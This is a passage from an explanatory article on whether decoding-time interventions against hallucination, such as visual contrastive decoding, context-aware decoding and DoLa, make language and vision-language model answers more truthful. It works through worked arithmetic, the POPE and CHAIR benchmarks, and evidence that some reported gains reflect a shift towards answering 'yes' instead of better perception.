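# Do decoding methods that reduce hallucination make answers more truthful?

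## What is being changed, and what would count as more truthful?

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and at each step a decoding rule picks the next piece from candidates the model has scored. A decoding-time intervention changes that choice without retraining the model. Researchers have proposed many such interventions to reduce hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or that the supplied text or image does not support. Their papers usually report better scores on hallucination tests, but it is still disputed whether the answers are more truthful or only closer to what the tests reward.

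### How a model picks its next token

A language model generates text in pieces called tokens. In English, a token may be a single letter, part of a word or a whole word such as "apple", according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

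In this example, a model has to continue "The capital of Australia is" and chooses among only three tokens. The logits are invented, but the arithmetic is real.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Probability if Sydney's logit drops by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3.0 | 57% | 74% |
| Sydney | 2.5 | 35% | 16% |
| Melbourne | 1.0 | 8% | 10% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives Canberra every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it names a wrong city in about 43 runs out of 100. Temperature is a constant that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. At 0.5, Canberra's probability rises to 72%.

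The last column shows the effect of an intervention that lowers Sydney's logit by one. Sampling then goes wrong in 26 runs out of 100, down from 43, while greedy decoding gains nothing because it was already right. So the same edit can look like a large improvement or none, depending on whether the baseline is sampling or greedy decoding. If the model had given Sydney the highest logit before the edit, greedy decoding would repeat the mistake on every run. The softmax doesn't check tokens against facts, so a high probability only means that training made the token likely. Greedy decoding can also miss a more probable sentence because, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out, the most probable token now can lead away from it.

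Many of the disputed interventions are forms of contrastive decoding. The system computes the token scores twice, once normally and once in a deliberately altered reference pass, and promotes tokens that score higher in the normal pass than in the reference pass. What the reference pass omits depends on the application. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, so that the model can use facts that were not in its training data. Here the reference pass can omit those passages.

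A vision-language model takes an image along with the text, so the reference pass can be given a degraded image. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into numbers, a further network aligns those numbers with the language model's inputs, and the language model writes the answer.

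### Why developers like these methods, and who can use them

Decoding methods are attractive mainly because they avoid the large amount of computation needed to fine-tune a model with tens of billions of parameters. They leave the weights unchanged and, as Wang and colleagues note, carry over to most models of the same general type. Rewriting the prompt takes even less computation, but it has to be redone for each task, and small changes of wording can shift the results considerably.

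The label "training-free" slightly overstates how little these methods require, though. A second pass adds computation at every token, and some methods need example data to choose their settings. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) found that four of the 15 core studies of methods that act on token scores relied on this kind of calibration.

The larger obstacle is access to token scores. At each step, a contrastive method has to read the scores of the candidate tokens and choose the next token using altered scores. The interfaces to leading commercial models mostly allow neither.

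- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop any request for logprobs (the logarithms of token probabilities) unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such setting; GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Where OpenAI has offered logprobs, it has offered only a few: OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide now archived, gives a maximum of five top candidates per position. On some models OpenAI also lets customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to a chosen token. But the customer fixes that bias in advance, and a contrastive method needs a fresh correction at every step.
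- **Anthropic.** The company runs a compatibility layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for logprobs and for token biases, and the logprobs field in its replies is always empty. On Claude 4.7 and later models it also rejects any temperature below 1, so a customer can't use that setting even to approach greedy decoding.
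- **Google.** J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, reported that these models returned no logprobs although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models. Another user of the forum posted the matching error message for two Gemini 3 previews in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*

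Providers could apply such methods behind the interface, but outsiders need models whose weights they can download, and most of the published evidence comes from open models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters. Huang's comparison of the main families of remedies shows that adding search results to the prompt, or checking a finished draft claim by claim, requires only text input and output, so outsiders can use these rival remedies without the weights.

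### Accurate, faithful, informative

"Truthful" covers several properties, and an answer can have some without the others. Factual accuracy is agreement with the world. Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied text or image, whether or not that source is right. Informativeness is how much correct and relevant content an answer gives.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide hallucinations into errors of fact and errors of faithfulness. A model that credits Thomas Edison with the telephone makes a factual error. A model that summarises a passage about the Nile and moves the river's source from the Great Lakes region to "mountain ranges" makes an error of faithfulness. In both cases the correct answer is obvious and is the same whichever standard one applies.

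In a harder example from Huang, a passage names the previous holder of an office, and a user asks who holds it today. Suppose the passage dates from 2021 and names Ruiz as mayor, and Okada has since taken over.

| Answer | Faithful to the passage? | True today? | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruiz." | Yes | No | No |
| "Okada." | No, the passage gives no support | Yes | Yes |
| "Ruiz in 2021; the passage doesn't settle who is mayor now." | Yes | Yes | Partly |
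| "I don't know." | No claim about the mayor | No claim about the mayor | No |

Huang counts copying the name from the passage as faithful, and so would an automatic scorer that looks for that name in the answer. One could quibble with the first row, though, since a passage from 2021 doesn't strictly support any claim about today.

If the question were instead "Who was mayor according to this document?", "Ruiz" would be right by every standard. An intervention that strengthens the passage's influence makes "Ruiz" a more likely answer to both questions. It would improve the score on a faithfulness test both times, but with the original question it would leave the user with a false belief.

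Declining to answer is a separate category. "I don't know" makes no claim about who is mayor, so on that point it is neither true nor false, and neither faithful nor unfaithful. A system that declined every question would never state a falsehood but would be useless, so an error rate means little without coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

For questions about images, accuracy and faithfulness are mostly the same. If the question is whether a photograph contains a dog, an answer that is faithful to the photograph is also accurate, although the answer key used to score it can still be wrong.

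### Two tests for images

Studies of vision-language models repeatedly use two tests. Both usually rely on MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked objects from 80 categories, such as person, chair and broccoli.

The first is POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, which Li and colleagues introduced. It consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?". The standard version uses 500 photographs and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. It comes in three variants, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

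- random: any objects that the annotators did not mark in the photograph;
- popular: the objects most frequent in the whole collection that are missing from this photograph;
- adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph, for example a keyboard where there is a mouse.

Each of POPE's three variants has 3,000 questions, and the "yes" half is the same in all three. A longer version adds photographs from two other collections and has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). POPE is still in regular use, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) and *Beyond Logits* (2026) both list it among their evaluations.

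The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes"). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). "Yes" and "no" answers affect F1 very differently. A model that always answers "yes" has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 66.7. A coin flip gets about 50, and a model that always answers "no" gets zero. None of the three uses the picture, and all have an accuracy of 50%.

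When Li and colleagues ran the adversarial variant of POPE, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question and got an F1 of 66.67, while LLaVA, a widely used open model, answered "yes" 99% of the time and got 66.98. This tendency to answer "yes" also weakens one of their arguments for the test. They reworded the POPE question in four ways and took the small changes in LLaVA's F1 as a sign of stability. But all four scores lay between 66.67 and 68.65, at or just above the score for always answering "yes", and a model that says "yes" to nearly everything will look stable under any wording.

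The answer key has errors too. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs. They found that 9.3% of the official "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. The mistakes therefore tend to favour models that lean towards "yes". With corrected labels, the model that had ranked first of 17 by average F1 dropped to tenth. The top scores were already close, so an improvement of about a point on the original labels is weak evidence.

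The second test looks at free descriptions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. A program reads a caption, maps its words onto the 80 MSCOCO categories with a list of synonyms ("player" counts as a person, and the "dog" in "hot dog" does not count as a dog), and compares the result with the objects that the annotators marked or that people mentioned in their own captions of the photograph. It yields two figures, and lower is better for both:

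- per object: falsely mentioned objects ÷ all objects mentioned;
- per caption: captions with at least one falsely mentioned object ÷ all captions.

In one CHAIR example, a model captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption mentions three objects, but the bench isn't in the photograph, so it scores 0.33 per object and 1 per caption. A second model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and it scored zero on both. It was right to leave out the bench, but it would have scored zero even if the bench had been real, because CHAIR doesn't count omissions. CHAIR also doesn't measure errors in colours, numbers or positions, or cover objects outside its fixed list, a restriction that *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) also notes.

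CHAIR is sensitive to how much a model writes. Li and colleagues asked the same models for "a short caption" and for "a brief description" of MSCOCO photographs, two requests that mean nearly the same thing. LLaVA's average caption grew from 64 to 91 words, and the share of its captions with a false object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. For mPLUG-Owl, the share rose from 25.4% to 76.8% as its captions nearly tripled in length. An intervention that only shortened captions could plausibly lower that share.

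### What a better score could mean

When a decoding method raises a test score, the model may have become better at telling true from false, or its outputs may have moved in a direction that the test happens to reward. For yes/no questions, these can be defined precisely as a gain in sensitivity and a threshold shift. Sensitivity is how well a model separates true cases from false ones, whatever its tendency to say "yes". A threshold shift is a change in how readily it says "yes", with sensitivity unchanged.

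In another example with invented numbers, a model answers the six POPE questions for one photograph. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three objects that are present, and 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3 for the three that are absent. Under greedy decoding it answers "yes" whenever the probability is above 0.5, and gets four of the six right. An intervention then lowers every probability by 0.08, regardless of what is in the picture. The 0.55 falls below 0.5, so the model gets five right and F1 rises from 75 to 86.

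The order of the six objects is unchanged, so the model still rates an absent object (0.7) above a present one (0.6). A second push of the same size makes the model wrongly answer "no" for the present object, which takes it back to four correct answers. To detect objects better, the model would have to rank the present object above the absent one, and a uniform push can't change the order.

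## How do the methods work, and why might they help?

An intervention has to change the scores of different tokens by different amounts to rank a present object above an absent one, so it needs information about which tokens are likely to be wrong. Contrastive methods get that information from the reference pass, in which the model has a degraded image or lacks the passage that should inform its answer. The model is expected to favour the false answer even more in that pass, so these methods treat tokens that score high there as suspect.

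### The shared formula

Huang gives a general formula for the score of a candidate token w, and it covers most of these methods:

`score(w) = a × log p_normal(w) − b × log p_reference(w)`

Here p_normal(w) and p_reference(w) are the probabilities that the two passes give the token, and a and b are weights. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Many papers use logits instead of log probabilities, which gives the same result because within one pass the two differ by a constant that the softmax cancels.

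The system scores only the tokens that pass the plausibility constraint. A token stays in if

`p_normal(w) ≥ β × (the top token's p_normal)`

The threshold β is usually 0.1, so a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

Most methods set a = 1 + α and b = α, where α is the contrast strength. The score is then log p_normal(w) + α × [log p_normal(w) − log p_reference(w)], which is the ordinary score plus a correction. The correction is zero if α = 0 or if the two passes give every token the same probability.

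For example, a model might be shown a photograph of a dog on a lawn, with no frisbee. The normal pass gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "frisbee" 0.3 and "grass" 0.2 (all the probabilities here are invented). The reference pass, which sees a noised copy of the photograph, gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. At contrast strength 1, each token's new probability is proportional to p_normal² ÷ p_reference. The formula yields 0.83, 0.18 and 0.20, and dividing by their sum gives 0.69, 0.15 and 0.16, so the probability of the wrong token, "frisbee", falls by half.

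The outcome depends entirely on what the noise does:

| Reference pass (dog / frisbee / grass) | After the contrast (dog / frisbee / grass) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.20 | 0.69 / 0.15 / 0.16 |
| 0.40 / 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.25 / 0.15 |
| 0.70 / 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.62 / 0.14 |

In the last row, the contrast creates an error by changing greedy decoding's answer from "dog" to "frisbee". This could happen if a pale patch on the lawn had prompted the wrong guess, because the noise would blur the patch too. The contrast suits errors that come from learned associations, but it can backfire when the model misreads something in the picture.

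The middle row shows that the correction can favour the true token even when the reference pass doesn't rank the false token first. The false token only has to be more likely, relative to the true one, in the reference pass than in the normal pass, a condition that *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives from the formula. Here, frisbee is 0.6 times as likely as dog in the normal pass and about 0.9 times as likely in the reference pass. *CONCOR* also points out that a larger α makes the correction bigger without changing its direction, so raising α can't fix a correction that favours the false token.

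### Why subtraction alone can promote absurd tokens

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) introduced both the formula and the constraint in *Contrastive Decoding* to generate long passages that stayed on topic and didn't repeat themselves. Their normal pass used a model with 13 billion parameters, and their reference was a model with 125 million. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic even more than large ones, so subtracting the small model's scores should remove those faults. Both weights were 1, so the score depended only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

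The ratio of two probabilities can be large even when both are tiny. In one of their examples, the large model gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of 0.1. It gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹, but this was about 40,000 times the small model's 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. The constraint removes such improbable tokens before the subtraction.

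Weights of 1 + α and α give some protection by themselves. With a = 2 and b = 1, "NetMessage" would score about 0.0001 on the scale where "frisbee" scored 0.18. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and their small probabilities add up during sampling.

Subtraction also undervalues easy, correct tokens. After "unic", the large and small models both give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the ratio is close to 1 and the score is close to zero. The constraint helps here by removing the alternatives. When β is 0.1, any token with a probability above about 0.91 is the only one left, because all the others together have less than a tenth of its probability.

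Because of this constraint, the contrast can only reorder the tokens that pass it. It can't correct an error to which the model gives more than about 91% probability, or introduce a true answer to which the model gives very little. The constraint also changes sampled text even without any subtraction, because it removes unlikely tokens that sampling would sometimes have drawn. A gain over plain sampling may therefore come from the constraint rather than the contrast.

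### Reference passes for images

Leng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed VCD (visual contrastive decoding). It repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model reads the image, the question and the answer so far, and scores every token.
2. It reads the same words with a copy of the image under random noise, and scores every token again.
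3. The system drops the tokens that fail the constraint. For the rest, it doubles the normal logits and subtracts the noised ones (α = 1, β = 0.1).
4. It samples a token from the result and appends it to the answer in both passes.

Their example is a picture of a black banana with the prompt "The color of the banana is". The first two columns of numbers below are the logits they report, and the third is calculated from those logits with their formula.

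| Token | Clean image | Noised image | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.72 | 12.57 | 20.87 |
| Dark | 14.45 | 11.84 | 17.06 |
| Green | 12.30 | 13.57 | 11.03 |
| Yellow | 11.27 | 14.74 | 7.80 |

With the noised image, the model ranks "yellow" first, as text about bananas would suggest. The contrast lowers the probability of "yellow" and raises that of "black" from 89% to 98% among these four tokens. As in the Canberra example, this helps only a system that samples, because "black" was already the most likely token.

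On a larger set of photographs, Leng and colleagues found that noise made models hallucinate more often both the most common MSCOCO objects and objects that usually appear with a dining table. This supports the rationale on average, but it doesn't show that noise favours "frisbee" over "dog" at the moment a model is about to name a frisbee. Other methods change the image differently. According to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), M3ID leaves the image out altogether, and HALC contrasts different fields of view of the same picture.

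Instruction contrast puts a misleading role, such as "You are a confused object detector", before the instruction and leaves the image unchanged (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*). The paper's reasoning applies most directly to models like InstructBLIP, where the network linking the vision encoder to the language model also reads the instruction and extracts the visual features relevant to it. A misleading instruction can therefore distort those features. LLaVA's linking network doesn't read the instruction, so the misleading role can act only inside the language model.

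On MSCOCO photographs, the prefix increased hallucination of common objects and of objects that tend to appear together. Encouraging prefixes also increased it, so the effect may come more from adding any role than from confusion. The paper's formula uses weights of 1 and λ, but later comparisons usually write the method with 1 + α and α, like the other methods.

Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024) object to both designs in *Self-Introspective Decoding*. When they gave models only the noised image or only the misleading instruction, accuracy on yes/no questions fell surprisingly little. The correct token usually still ranked highest in the reference pass, so subtracting that pass did little to promote it. In open-ended descriptions, models tended to refuse the misleading instruction, so the subtraction penalises the wording of a refusal, which is unrelated to the objects in the picture.

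Their alternative, SID (self-introspective decoding), damages the image inside the model. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and in each layer attention weights determine how much each position draws on the others. SID's reference pass works as follows:

1. The first few layers (three in LLaVA-1.5, five in InstructBLIP) run on the whole image, which the model represents as a sequence of image tokens.
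2. The system ranks the image tokens by how much attention the latest position pays to them.
3. Only the lowest-ranked 10% continue through the remaining layers.

If the question is about a cup in the foreground, the reference pass keeps mostly background. The ranking changes with every new token of the answer, so the reference loses whatever part of the image the model is currently describing. Huo and colleagues want the reference to keep enough of the scene to suggest objects that usually appear with the true one, but not the true object itself. They argue that dropping the whole image produces "aimless" hallucinations, and that subtracting those doesn't help. With only the least attended tokens, LLaVA-1.5 answered about 50% of yes/no questions correctly, which is chance level, so SID's reference does lose most of what the answer depends on.

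They also tried the reverse, adding the scores from a pass that keeps the *most* attended tokens. With greedy decoding on the adversarial variant of POPE, this raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.1%, while SID's subtraction raised it to 83.3%. They argue that adding mostly strengthens the output the model would have produced anyway, whereas subtracting targets objects that usually appear together.

### Reference passes for text

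*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han et al., 2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD) for questions that come with a passage. The reference pass leaves out the passage, so it shows what the model would answer from memory.

Shi and colleagues start from the ratio of a token's probability with the passage to its probability without it, which measures how many times likelier the passage makes the token. CAD multiplies the token's probability with the passage by this ratio raised to the power α, and taking logarithms gives the weights 1 + α and α. They set α to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for tasks in which the passage contradicts the model's memory. They do not describe a plausibility constraint.

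In the paper's example, the passage lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the question is how many the country has won. LLaMA, an open model with older training data, still answered "Two". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that with the passage, the model gives "two" a probability of 0.5, "three" 0.4 and all other answers 0.1. Without the passage, it gives "two" 0.8, "three" 0.1 and all other answers 0.1. At α = 1, the method raises "three" to 0.80 and lowers "two" to 0.16.

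If the passage is outdated, like the one that named Ruiz as mayor, the same arithmetic would make the wrong answer more likely. Later versions vary the strength of the contrast to handle unreliable passages.

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes the reference from an earlier layer of the same pass, so it needs neither a passage nor a second pass. Normally only the last layer's state goes through the output step that produces logits. DoLa also sends earlier layers' states through that step, so each of those layers yields its own probabilities for the next token. It then uses the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's as the reference.

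The measure of disagreement is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q) ÷ 2, it is

`JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q ÷ M)`

where the sums run over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and largest when they have no tokens in common. DoLa makes the choice afresh for each token, among the even-numbered layers of one block of the stack. Developers choose the block beforehand with validation data.

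The rationale for DoLa is that facts emerge in a model's later layers. When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its probabilities for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for "was", "the" and words copied from the question had settled by the middle layers. In another illustration, about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is about equally probable at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes more probable towards the end. If Seattle's probability were 0.5 in both the early layer and the final layer, and Olympia's rose from 0.05 to 0.4, the ratios of final to early probability would be 1 and 8, so DoLa would choose Olympia.

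DoLa ranks tokens by those ratios because it sets both weights to 1, like the original method, which removes the model's ordinary score from the calculation. This makes the constraint (again with a threshold of 0.1) more important than in VCD. Chuang and colleagues also added a penalty on repeated tokens, because long outputs sometimes repeated earlier sentences. The Nobel example shows that late layers still change the predictions for names and dates, but it doesn't show that these changes always favour the correct answer. A token's probability can also grow across layers when the token is wrong.

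Other text methods deliberately weaken the reference. DeCoRe does this by switching off attention heads (units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights) that retrieve information from earlier in the text. Induced-hallucination contrast uses either a model prompted to hallucinate or a separate negative model trained to do so. Huang warns that such a reference may have lost ordinary language ability as well as truthfulness, in which case the subtraction rewards both.

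### Editing internal states instead

Papers often compare contrastive decoding with methods that intervene before the model produces any scores. Activation steering adds a fixed vector v to the model's internal state h at a chosen layer, changing it to h + λv, where λ sets the strength. Developers can obtain v by running the model on contrasting examples, such as true and false statements, and averaging the difference between the resulting states. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a well-known example, trains simple classifiers to find attention heads that separate true statements from false ones, then shifts those heads' outputs while the model writes.

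Other methods change the attention weights, for instance by raising the weight of a marked passage. OPERA, which is often used as a comparison in image studies, tracks several candidate answers at once and penalises those in which attention focuses too heavily on a few tokens already written. If the pattern persists, it goes back and chooses again. It does not adjust scores against a reference pass or edit internal states.

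A steering vector needs no second pass, but developers have to choose the layer, direction and strength, often with labelled examples, and a fixed vector changes the model's activations in the same way for every question. A contrastive correction varies with each token and image, which is useful only if the corrections tend to favour true answers.

### The designers' case

These methods might help because models often contain information that their answers don't express. Some of the best evidence for this comes from critics of contrastive decoding. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered "yes", some rightly and some wrongly. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to tell whether the object was really in the picture. The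 classifier could do so from the eighth layer onwards, even when the model went on to answer wrongly. A method that changes only the last step may therefore be able to use this information to correct the answer without more training.

A plausible reason why the image information is underused is that, in a typical vision-language model, the image enters only once, at the input, and a network trained mostly on text generates the whole answer. Patterns learned from text can then override the evidence, as they can without any image. Shi and colleagues give the instruction to write a quote that ends in the word "early", followed by "Better late than". Ordinary decoding completes the proverb with "never", while CAD, with the instruction removed from its reference pass, produces "early".

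A reference pass can measure the habit on the question being asked. Running the model without the evidence shows what it would have said, so nobody has to list in advance which objects go with dining tables or which facts have changed since training. Diffusion models use the same arithmetic to make a generated image follow its prompt more closely. They compute one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then extrapolate from the second through the first. The VCD and CAD papers both cite this precedent. It is a good reason to expect outputs to follow the image or passage more closely, but a weaker reason to expect them to be truer.

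Finally, the correction is cheap and reversible. A developer can set α to zero and have the original model back, or use different strengths for different requests. Huo and colleagues timed LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial POPE questions:

| Method | Time | Relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 494 s | 1.0 |
| SID | 668 s | 1.4 |
| VCD | 904 s | 1.8 |
| Instruction contrast | 974 s | 2.0 |
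| OPERA | 2,643 s | 5.4 |

SID takes less compute than VCD because most of its reference pass runs on a tenth of the image. DoLa adds only a small delay, since the early layers have to run anyway.

If a false answer comes from habit, and the model already rates the true answer as plausible, it is reasonable to expect these methods to help. Their only drawbacks seem to be some extra computation and the risk of turning a right answer into a wrong one, as in the frisbee example.

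### What each method has to assume

All the methods need the true token to pass the constraint, or at least to be a likely candidate. Each method also relies on an assumption about its reference pass that can be tested experimentally.

| Method | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | Noise weakens the true token more than the false one | Corrections that raise false objects as readily as true ones |
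| Instruction contrast | The misleading instruction makes the model favour absent objects | A reference pass that refuses, or answers as well as the normal pass |
| SID | The least attended parts of the image suggest typical errors but not the true answer | Signs of the true object in the reference pass |
| CAD | Where the passage and the model's memory disagree, the passage is right | More false answers when the passage is wrong or out of date |
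| DoLa | True answers gain more than false ones between the early layer and the last | True and false answers that rise together |

For the image methods, Chen and colleagues measured how often the condition holds. Using 2,000 MSCOCO photographs, they asked the model to choose from five objects, only one of which was present, and compared the two passes' raw scores before any constraint. The figures are the share of questions on which the contrast raised the true object's score relative to the average for the four false ones.

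| Model | VCD | Instruction contrast | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.6% | 93.6% | 74.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 60.8% | 83.3% | 97.0% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.9% | 42.4% | 75.1% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 40.9% | 5.6% | 88.3% |

VCD's correction moved the scores in the wrong direction on most questions in three of the four models. Instruction contrast did worst on InstructBLIP, even though its rationale seemed strongest for that design. But the question format also matters. With the larger InstructBLIP, instruction contrast moved the scores in the right direction on 86% of questions when more than one of the five objects was present. Whether the assumption holds therefore seems to depend on the combination of method, model and task, so success with one model is weak evidence that a method will work with another.

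The size of the wrong corrections matters too. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, SID corrected 288 wrong answers and made 81 right answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.5%. When Chen and colleagues tripled the contrast strength, SID's accuracy fell to 77.2% and VCD's fell from 69.2% to 63.3%. Instruction contrast, whose corrections rarely pointed the wrong way on this model, improved from 77.5% to 83.2%.

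Bendre and colleagues found a more basic problem on yes/no questions. The classifier that could detect from the normal pass whether an object was present could also detect it from the reference passes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for instruction contrast. Subtraction largely cancels whatever both passes contain, so the contrast can't bring out this information, even though the designers are right that the model has it. These measurements cover one 7-billion-parameter model, and choosing from five objects may give the contrast more usable information than a yes/no question does.

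DoLa's assumption has held up poorly outside the models its designers tested. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers of several open models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both probabilities stayed low through the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. Because the early layers give both answers almost no probability, they can't indicate which one to promote.

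## Do better yes/no scores show that a model sees better?

Better yes/no scores mostly don't show that a model sees better in the case researchers have studied most closely, VCD on LLaVA-1.5. VCD raised the model's POPE scores largely by making it say "yes" more often, and the model got no better at telling present objects from absent ones. The evidence on some other methods is more favourable.

### The original gains

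Leng and colleagues tested VCD on three models, using the longer version of POPE. VCD beat ordinary sampling on every model and every variant, by up to 5.8 points of accuracy and 7.4 points of F1. These are the results for the random variant on MSCOCO photographs:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.1 → 91.4 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 81.3 → 87.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 95.6 → 94.6 | 72.8 → 81.9 | 82.7 → 87.8 |
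| InstructBLIP | 81.7 → 88.6 | 79.2 → 79.3 | 80.4 → 83.7 |

Higher recall alone doesn't show that a model has become better at detecting objects, because a model that simply says "yes" more often will also find more of the objects that are present. Leng and colleagues nevertheless took the higher recall of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL as a sign of better object detection.

InstructBLIP doesn't fit that explanation. Its recall hardly changed and its precision rose by seven points, so it wrongly said that about 10% of the absent objects were present, down from 18%. This looks like better perception, but it could also come from less randomness in the answers, because the baseline used sampling.

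### The same test with greedy decoding

Greedy decoding has no randomness for an intervention to remove, which makes the comparison cleaner. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, used it with LLaVA-1.5-7B and recorded how often the model said "yes" as well as how often it was right. Two of their results:

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
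| MSCOCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| MSCOCO, random | Greedy with VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy with VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% |

GQA is one of the two additional photo collections in the longer version of POPE. The right answer is "yes" for exactly half of the questions in both the MSCOCO and GQA sets. The model had said "yes" too rarely on the MSCOCO questions, so a push towards "yes" helped, but the same push did harm on the GQA questions, where the model already said "yes" too often.

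The longer POPE has nine sets of questions, three variants for each of three collections. VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's greedy accuracy on two sets and lowered it on seven, and the average fell from 84.8% to 83.3%. SID, which also made the model say "yes" more often, raised accuracy on only one. This is hard to reconcile with the gain that Huo and colleagues reported for SID on adversarial questions, but the results differ at least partly in how well the unaided model did. It scored only 79.1% in Huo and colleagues' run. In Yin and colleagues' run on the adversarial MSCOCO questions, it scored 83.6% with greedy decoding, and SID lowered that to 82.3%.

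The push towards "yes" comes from the reference pass. On these questions, noise mostly made the model miss things that were there, whereas VCD's designers expected it to make the model see things that weren't. When Yin and colleagues gave the model only the noised MSCOCO photographs, it said "yes" to 28.2% of the random questions and was right 76.7% of the time. These two figures imply that it recognised only 55% of the present objects, down from 76% with the clean image, and wrongly affirmed about 1.5% of the absent ones, down from 2.1%. The reference pass therefore leans towards "no", and subtracting it moves the answer towards "yes".

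(The matching figures for SID's reference pass contain an error. They give 79.0% accuracy with 23.6% "yes" answers, but on balanced questions a model that says "yes" that rarely can't be right more than 73.6% of the time.)

In one of the paper's examples, the model wrongly answers that a picture contains four uncut fruits, and with VCD the answer is still four. As the noise increases, the model's answer drops to three, then two, then zero. The noise removes objects from the model's view rather than adding ones that aren't there.

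### Separating sensitivity from the threshold

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, gives a standard way to tell a gain in sensitivity from a threshold shift. It needs two rates:

- the hit rate, which is the share of present objects for which the model says "yes" (the same as recall);
- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of absent objects for which it says "yes".

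When half of the objects are present, both follow from the published figures:

`hit rate = accuracy + share of "yes" answers − 0.5`

`false-alarm rate = share of "yes" answers − accuracy + 0.5`

The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the model says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Across many questions, the evidence for present objects forms one bell curve and the evidence for absent objects forms another, lower on the scale. Sensitivity, written d-prime, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. If the curves have the same width, then

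`d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)`

`threshold = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]`

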